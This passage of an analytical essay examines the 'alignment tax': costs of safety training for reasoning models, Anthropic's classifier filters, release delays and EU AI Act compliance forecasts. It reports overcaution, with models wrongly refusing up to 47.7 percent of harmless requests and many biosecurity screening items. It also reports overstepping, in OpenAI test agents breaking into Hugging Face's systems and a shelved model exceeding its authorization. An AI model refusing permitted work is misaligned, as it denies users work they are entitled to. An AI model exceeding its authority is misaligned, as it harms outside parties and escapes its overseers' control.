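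| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 safety examples. Training with short refusals took about ten minutes on eight processors and cut harmful answers from 60.4 percent of responses to 0.8 percent. But the model then scored lower than the model it was built from, which had no reasoning training and averaged 40.8. The longer examples lowered the score less but left harmful answers at 30.8 percent. For another model, LIMO, the longer examples reduced accuracy on a graduate-level science test by 8 points without reducing harmful answers, which rose slightly from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

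Xie and colleagues suspected that the examples did damage because another model or a person had written them, in a style unlike the target model's own. They had the target model reword each example and then trained it on the new version. With the short refusals, the loss fell from 39 points to 9, but the average safety score also fell, from 99.5 to 96.3. The comparison is cleaner with a different set of examples, because the average safety score was 98.4 either way. Rewording those examples reduced the loss from 37 points to 16, so more than half of the tax in that experiment was due to how the examples were written.

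SAVeR² changes the training process itself. At each step, it calculates which change to the model would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. It also trains the model on reasoning problems alongside the safety training. The largest model tested, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on a general knowledge test.

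With differences this small, the size of the tax depends on how researchers calculate it. Sun and colleagues define it as the score before safety training minus the score afterward, or zero if the score rose. By that definition, the 14B model's tax was zero, because its average score rose by half a point. But it lost 0.8 points on a math test and 3.1 on the knowledge test while gaining on three others. Applying the formula to each of the five tests separately and averaging the results gives a tax of about 0.8 points. And if the model had answered one fewer question correctly on a 30-question math competition, its average would have fallen slightly instead of rising.

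In 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defined the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. It also concluded that even the better methods left a slight loss. The SAVeR² results suggest that the loss in test scores can be too small to detect reliably, at least for some models.

### Wrongly refused requests

Sun and colleagues found that SAVeR² also made the 7B model refuse more harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate rose from 4.7 percent before safety training to 47.7 percent afterward, or to 22.3 percent with extra training meant to prevent such mistakes. The safety scores reported alongside the model's reasoning results match the version without the extra training, so the near-zero loss of reasoning seems to have been measured on the version that refused almost half of these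 requests.

Those requests were designed to be difficult, so the model would refuse a far smaller share of requests in ordinary use. But some legitimate jobs consist largely of difficult requests. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether AI models could screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed every sequence but provided no protection, because it approved all the hazardous ones and every harmless one except one.

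Content moderation is a similar case, because moderators have to read offensive material to remove it. In preliminary tests for *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderation, OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B failed to respond to more than 90 percent of the items. *GMP* attributes the failures to safety training, but most were blank responses, so some may have had a technical cause.

### Constitutional Classifiers

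The best before-and-after evidence comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what a model answers for information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that the filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of conversations with a refusal by 0.38 percentage points.

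A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the computing cost of a new version at roughly 1 percent and its refusal rate at 0.05 percent, a drop of 87 percent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give a more detailed comparison:

| System | Computing used by filters (previous system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
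| Previous system | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the reduction in computing came from not running a large filter on every conversation. In the final system, a probe first examines numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer, which adds almost no computing. Only about 5.5 percent of traffic then goes to a larger filter. This last change cut computing by a factor of eight, but refusals rose from 0.036 to 0.050 percent.

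Newer models and software also lowered the cost. Replacing the single filter with a small filter and a larger one cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, but just updating the single filter would have cut it by a factor of three. Better design and general technical progress both contributed, as they did with airbags.

The fall from 23.7 percent to 1 percent is harder to interpret than the table because the two percentages have different baselines. The older figure is relative to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newer one is relative to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model. A filter that costs $1 per thousand queries adds 5 percent to the cost of a model that takes $20 to run for those queries, but only 1 percent to the cost of one that takes $100. The table compares the filters directly and shows a drop of 96.5 percent.

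The size of the fall in refusals depends even more on the starting point. Anthropic's figure of 87 percent is measured from the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent. Measured from the previous system in the table, the fall is only 32 percent. The 2025 filters, however, covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated that similar filters for all four kinds of weapon would refuse about 1.74 percent of traffic, which would make the fall 97 percent. An earlier prototype with the broader coverage had refused about 44 percent.

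The refusal rates also measure slightly different things. The 0.38 points come from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so they represent about 19 conversations. The 0.05 percent is a share of individual queries, and one conversation can contain many. Anthropic measured it by running the filters alongside live traffic for a month. It includes every query the system flagged, even any that were rightly flagged, so the share of harmless queries wrongly refused may be lower.

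According to Cunningham and colleagues, the new system protects better than the old one, so the savings don't appear to come from weaker protection. If that is right, the cost of a given level of protection fell by more than the table shows. The evidence is convincing that the cost fell, but not on exactly how much, because the systems guarded different models, the tests changed along the way, and Anthropic both built the filters and measured them.

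An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are most affected. The 2025 filters blocked 26 percent of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.5 percent in an easier one. A chemist might find the filters a serious obstacle even if most users never notice them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, when used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did.

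### Labor and delay

These percentages exclude the work of developing the filters. The 2025 paper lists more than 40 authors and its successor nearly 30, but neither paper states how much time they spent. As with airbag tooling, a company that can spread the cost of this work over more queries pays less per query.

Even with a full record of staff time, it would be hard to separate alignment from other work. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Much of that work isn't alignment, because customers want a service that stays online and protects their data whether or not the model behaves as intended. The engineers' salaries would be easy to add up, but the main cost to the company is whatever they would otherwise have built.

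Delays became more visible in the same year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) it uses to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

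Pausing training for two weeks did not necessarily delay a product by two weeks. Engineers may have used the time and the computers for something else, or another task may already have been holding up the release. The pause also may not belong in the alignment tax. A company that had ignored alignment entirely might have suffered the same break-in, or a worse one, and had to stop training to deal with it. In that case, the pause resulted partly from too little alignment.

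In September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. But the alignment tax is measured against the unaligned alternative, which may not have been worth much here. Few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so some of this delay is ordinary quality control.

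The cost of a delay also depends on whether it pushes back the next model. Suppose a new model would earn a company an extra $50 million a week for 40 weeks, until its successor replaces it, for a total of $2 billion. If the release slips by four weeks and the successor arrives on schedule, the company loses $200 million. If the successor slips by four weeks too, the company still earns the $2 billion, only later, unless customers have moved to a competitor in the meantime. OpenAI could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so its loss from shelving the new model was at most the difference between what the two would have earned.

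Delay may therefore have been one of the largest parts of the alignment tax in 2026, but nobody can reliably estimate its size. The fall in the cost of filters doesn't show that the tax as a whole fell.

### Methods that do not exist yet

Most of the measurements above cover only one part of alignment: getting a model to refuse dangerous requests or blocking its answers to them. A filter built to detect information about weapons, even if it adds only 1 percent to computing costs, will not keep an agent within its authorized limits. Developers don't yet have a reliable way to do that for the most capable systems, so they can't measure what it costs.

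The alignment tax could vary widely depending on the kind of check an agent needs. A probe that could detect that the agent was about to exceed its instructions might add almost no computing. Having a second model of the same size repeat every step would roughly double the computing. If a person had to approve each action, the agent might no longer be worth using. We could not learn which of these is closest by averaging today's measurements.

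The direction of the effect could also change as models grow. In the experiment by Askell and colleagues, the same prompt made small models worse at programming and large ones better, so tests on the small models alone would have wrongly predicted a tax for the large ones. The reverse could happen if a method depends on people checking a model's answers and more capable models produce work that is hard to check.

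The alignment tax can fall quickly once a method works, as it did with the early filters. The prototype refused 44 percent of traffic, and its tax was far too high for practical use, but engineers could improve it because they could see which harmless requests it blocked and which computations it didn't need. If a problem has no solution yet, even one with a high tax, there is no starting figure from which to calculate a rate of decline.

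## Should forecasts of the alignment tax be lowered?

The closest regulators come to forecasting the alignment tax is estimating what an AI law will cost companies. The two costs only partly overlap, because a law can require paperwork that makes no model safer, and a company can spend money on alignment work that no law requires. But cost forecasts for AI laws resemble the older regulatory estimates, and people already dispute them for similar reasons.

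### The €31 billion estimate for the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who is admitted to a school. A team led by the Brussels think tank CEPS estimated the cost of compliance in a report for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The team assumed a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop. They added up the minutes of work and the purchases that each duty would require, and arrived at €29,277 a year, about 17 percent of the development cost.

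A few months later the Center for Data Innovation published a much more alarming forecast, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which also put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025. This was not strictly an industry forecast, because the center belongs to an American think tank, though Tech Monitor describes the think tank as pro-industry.

Mueller had started from the numbers of Renda and colleagues at CEPS. CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably applied the 17 percent to all spending on AI, whereas Renda's team had assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. The team had also allowed for companies getting better at complying, and had deducted work that companies would do without the law. This deduction grew from 9 percent of the cost in 2020 to 36 percent in 2025.

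The effect of each assumption can be calculated from the higher of the team's two projections for the European AI market. These are total costs for 2021 to 2025:

| Share of AI systems covered | No deduction | With deduction for existing practice and learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

Mueller's estimate matches the highest figure, which is 13 times the lowest. Coverage accounts for a factor of ten, and the deduction for a factor of 1.3. The two sides also disagreed about the cost per system, but most of the gap comes from how many systems each counted. Similarly, most of the gap between GM and NHTSA came from how many cars each expected to have airbags.

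Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent was arbitrary, and that the sectors the law treats as high-risk make up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. But 35 percent coverage would give about €11 billion, not €31 billion. CEPS also pointed out that the law covers only particular uses of AI within those sectors. Still, the 10 percent was an assumption, and Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the true share was unknown. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) later argued that the draft defined AI so broadly that it would regulate a wide range of ordinary software.

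The Commission also said that companies already have to make their products accurate and robust to sell them. Mueller replied that if this were true, it would undermine the case for the law. He had a point, since work that companies would do anyway is neither a cost nor a benefit of a rule. But some companies may do this work while others don't. The law would then cost the careful companies little and still change what the others do.

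The estimated cost per system may be too low. Renda and colleagues valued labor at €32 an hour, and most of the experts at one of their workshops said this was too little for AI specialists. Doubling the rate would raise the annual cost to about €40,250. The estimate also leaves out fees for outside lawyers and consultants.

A larger omission is the quality management system, the set of internal procedures that the law requires of companies that provide high-risk AI. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, but they left it out of their market-wide projections. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said that including it would be misleading because most companies making AI already have one. Mueller included it in his figure of up to €400,000 for a small business. If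 many small companies have no such system, the official forecast omits a whole category of cost, as the forecast for audits of financial controls did.

### Newer forecasts

Later estimates of the AI Act's cost are mostly higher than the Commission's. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, puts the cost at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. Renda and colleagues had forecast €347 million to €726 million for 2025. DIGITALEUROPE's earlier report, *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), relied on interviews with nine small companies that the association had chosen itself. But Germany's statistical office, a government body, also produced a high estimate in 2024. It put the cost of a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*.

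In November 2025 the Commission also proposed simplifying the law by giving smaller companies lighter duties, including simpler technical documentation. It claims this would save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025), which is between a third and two-thirds of what Renda and colleagues expected all companies to spend in 2025. Either the market has grown more than they assumed, their forecast was too low, or the claimed saving is too high.

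The best-documented forecast for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, is very low. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of testing and paperwork at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment in a model. The Future Society is an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to prefer a low figure. It based its estimate on the European Parliament's draft, which it considered the most demanding version under negotiation.

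The percentage is lowest for the largest models because they cost so much to build:

| Calculations used in training | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in training would lengthen internal testing by a third. If testing also grew tenfold, the larger model would cost about €37 million to test and document. That is 26 times as much, but still less than 2 percent of the investment. The estimate excludes the cost of correcting problems that the tests find and the cost of releasing a model late, either of which could be more than the cost of the tests.

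Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, has tried another method for state laws. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours of work. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* compares their answers with official forecasts for two sets of California rules:

| Hours in the first year | Official | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
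|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Automated decisions | 360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |

*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, the LessWrong version of the article, concludes that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs and that official forecasts are probably too low. But in its own numbers, ChatGPT's whole range for automated decisions is below the official figure. The chatbots' answers are themselves forecasts, and may repeat assumptions from compliance estimates in their training data, so they can't be treated as three independent checks.

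Rinehart (2025) used the same method in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* and estimated that the bill, which covers automated decisions, would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years.

### What can be checked so far

It is too early to tell which of these forecasts is closest. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*). Niestadt's 2026 briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, explains that governments were slow to name the authorities responsible and that technical standards were late. In the United States, audits under an Illinois law start in 2028, and New York will not enforce its law on advanced models until January 2027 (Morrison Foerster,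 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so companies have already spent money on them. But models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The official code of practice gives no cost figure. As quoted in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, it states only that work on serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

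When actual costs become available, they may be for different rules than the ones in the forecast. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that its successor, SB 53, left out both requirements. A forecast for SB 1047 can't be checked against what companies spend on SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The Commission's 2025 proposal would likewise drop a registration duty for some AI systems, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. If researchers compare the 2021 forecast with costs under the amended law, the forecast may look too high simply because the law became easier to meet.

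### The argument from past overestimates

*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) draws an explicit analogy with car safety. It says that industries deny a harm, then call for more study, then argue that the market will fix it. After regulation, each industry "discovers that compliance is cheaper than predicted". The essay applies this pattern to technology companies that oppose rules on privacy and algorithmic transparency, and concludes that these companies should have to explain why this time is different.

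The essay offers no cost figures, and the reviews of past forecasts are more mixed than it suggests. Official forecasts of unit cost, for example, were too low about as often as too high in the sample that Harrington and colleagues studied. It also doesn't discuss alignment. To conclude from the history of airbags that forecasts of the alignment tax are too high, we would need something like these premises:

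1. The people who make the forecasts have a motive to exaggerate.
2. A method that works already exists.
3. Most of the cost is for a component that companies can reproduce.
4. Adoption leads companies to make far more of that component.
5. The requirement stays the same while the cost falls.

Carmakers had a motive to overstate costs, since they made their highest forecasts while they were fighting the airbag rule. An AI company that opposes a bill has the same motive. But a company that sells a safeguard benefits from a low figure, and Anthropic measured the cost of its own filters. Researchers who want AI development to slow down may stress how hard alignment is, although they would not have to pay for it. The right correction therefore depends on who made the forecast, and some forecasts may need to be raised.

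The greatest difference between airbags and alignment is that airbags already worked when most of the forecasts were made. GM had sold more than 10,000 cars with them by then, so the dispute was mainly about price. Nobody has shown that any method can align AI systems much more capable than today's. Evidence that working products usually become cheaper doesn't help much in predicting whether anyone can invent such a method or how much that would cost.

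Industries have often been wrong to call a requirement impossible. Plastics manufacturers said they couldn't meet limits on vinyl chloride, then made large improvements within weeks. However, researchers can measure the cost of compliance only where companies managed to comply, so the record leaves out requirements that nobody could meet. Some expected technologies also fall short, as ethanol from farm waste did. Fuel companies could buy substitutes, but a company that can't align a very capable system may have to leave it unreleased.

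Some of the alignment tax pays for reproducible components, such as filters, which have already become much cheaper. But testers have to evaluate each new model, and if it can do things that earlier models could not, they may need new tests and may not know what to look for.

Filters also build up volume much faster than evaluations. A company with many users runs a filter an enormous number of times from the first day, so its engineers have an incentive to make it cheaper whether or not a rule requires it. Evaluators learn from each model they test, and The Future Society counted only ten models above 10^24 calculations in 2023. There are many more now, but a company still releases only a handful of major models a year, while carmakers fit millions of airbags. Even if evaluation costs fell as much with each doubling of volume as airbag costs did, the doublings would take much longer.

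The requirement is also less stable. Carmakers could design airbags knowing that the physics of a crash would be the same ten years later. But people who want to misuse a model change their methods once a filter blocks them, so the filter has to improve just to give the same protection. New models may also need controls that older ones did not. For instance, a chatbot that only answers questions doesn't need a safeguard that keeps an agent from attacking other companies' computers.

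### A separate adjustment for each part

These premises hold for some costs and not others, so it makes little sense to cut a forecast of the whole alignment tax by a single percentage. For example, a hypothetical company expects safety work on its next model to cost $200 million: $50 million for the filters' computing, $30 million for evaluators' labor, and $120 million for a four-week delay that loses $30 million a week.

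The company halves its estimate for filters because they already work and engineers are still improving them. It raises the estimate for labor by a fifth because the new model will be harder to test. It leaves the estimate for delay alone, since it has no good evidence on whether that is too high or too low. All of these adjustments are illustrative, as are the ranges:

| Part | Original forecast | Adjusted forecast | Range |
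|---|---|---|---|
| Filter computing | $50 million | $25 million | $10–50 million |
| Evaluation labor | $30 million | $36 million | $24–60 million |
| Delay | $120 million | $120 million | $60–240 million |
| Total | $200 million | $181 million | $94–350 million |

Halving the cost of filters lowers the total by only about 10 percent. If the company had halved the whole forecast because airbags became cheaper, it would have budgeted $100 million, close to the bottom of the range.

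The parts also affect each other. Suppose evaluation is the only thing holding up the release, and better tools would let the evaluators finish in two weeks instead of four. The company would avoid losing $60 million in sales, which is twice the original budget for the evaluators' labor. It might therefore be worth hiring more evaluators, which would increase the labor cost but lower the total.

So far the example assumes that the company knows how to make the model safe. Suppose instead there is a one-in-ten chance that the existing methods fail and the release slips by a year, at a cost of $1,560 million. The expected cost of delay is then

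0.9 × $120 million + 0.1 × $1,560 million = $264 million

and the expected total rises to $325 million. A small chance of having no working method thus outweighs all the savings on filters. As in Simpson's examples of skewed costs, a forecast of $325 million would usually look far too high but could still be right on average.

These figures cover only the company's own losses. Delay can also harm the public if the product would have made people safer. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* makes this argument, claiming that driverless cars are now far safer than human drivers and that slowing them down protected no one. That is a reason to count lost benefits when estimating the social cost of a delay. But the argument relies on knowing how the technology turned out, and a company deciding whether to release a new model does not know that.

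### Falling costs may come too late

The first AI company to adopt a safeguard may lose money on it, as Ford reportedly did on its first airbags, even if the safeguard would be cheap in the long run. If the safeguard adds 10 percent to the company's costs this year but would add only 3 percent after others adopt it, the company may decide to wait. If every company waits, the cost may stay at 10 percent.

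A rule that covers all competitors can solve this problem, because no company then loses customers to a rival that skips the safeguard. But early adopters still pay the higher cost, and rivals in countries without the rule could keep their advantage.

AI systems may also change faster than engineers can make safeguards more efficient. In another invented example, a new safeguard uses 20 percent extra computing at first, and engineers halve that every year. If the safeguard remains useful for four years, the extra computing falls to 1.25 percent. If models change so much that companies need a new safeguard every six months, the extra computing never falls below about 14 percent, because each replacement starts again at 20 percent.

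### Copying software and automating the work

Some of these objections have good replies. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a company doesn't need a new factory or millions of sales before a better design pays off. The cost of the Ford airbag took more than a decade to fall by half, while Anthropic cut the computation its filters use by much more than half in about a year. If companies publish their methods, competitors can use them without repeating the research.

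Copying a safety tool is not always enough, though. A probe that reads a model's internal calculations has to be retrained for a different model, because the same numbers mean something else in that model. Companies may also keep their best methods secret. And free copies of a filter do not reduce the hours people spend evaluating a new model.

AI could reduce those hours. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) predicts that future systems will perform many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. In Renda and colleagues' figures for the AI Act, about €23,800 of the €29,277 total is for staff time, so halving that time would lower the total by about 40 percent. But €7,764 of the total is for human oversight, and a company can't give all of that work to another AI system without defeating its purpose. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can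 AI Policy Capitalize?* acknowledges that some costs may be hard to reduce through automation.

The article also proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools can automate compliance with it. This would protect companies from high early costs and make it easier for small ones to comply. Applied to alignment, it could also leave the most capable systems without safeguards until the tools exist. A company that would rather not comply would have little reason to develop them, and if most of the demand for such tools comes from rules, they might take a long time to appear.

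Using AI for alignment research could lower the tax more than automating paperwork would, because it might produce the methods that are still missing. But people would have to check the results, and this would be hardest where the AI understands the problem better than they do. If they can't tell whether the AI is reliable, they have to solve part of the alignment problem before they can safely use its work. The same tools can also speed up research that makes models more capable, which could increase the number of safety tasks even as each one becomes cheaper.
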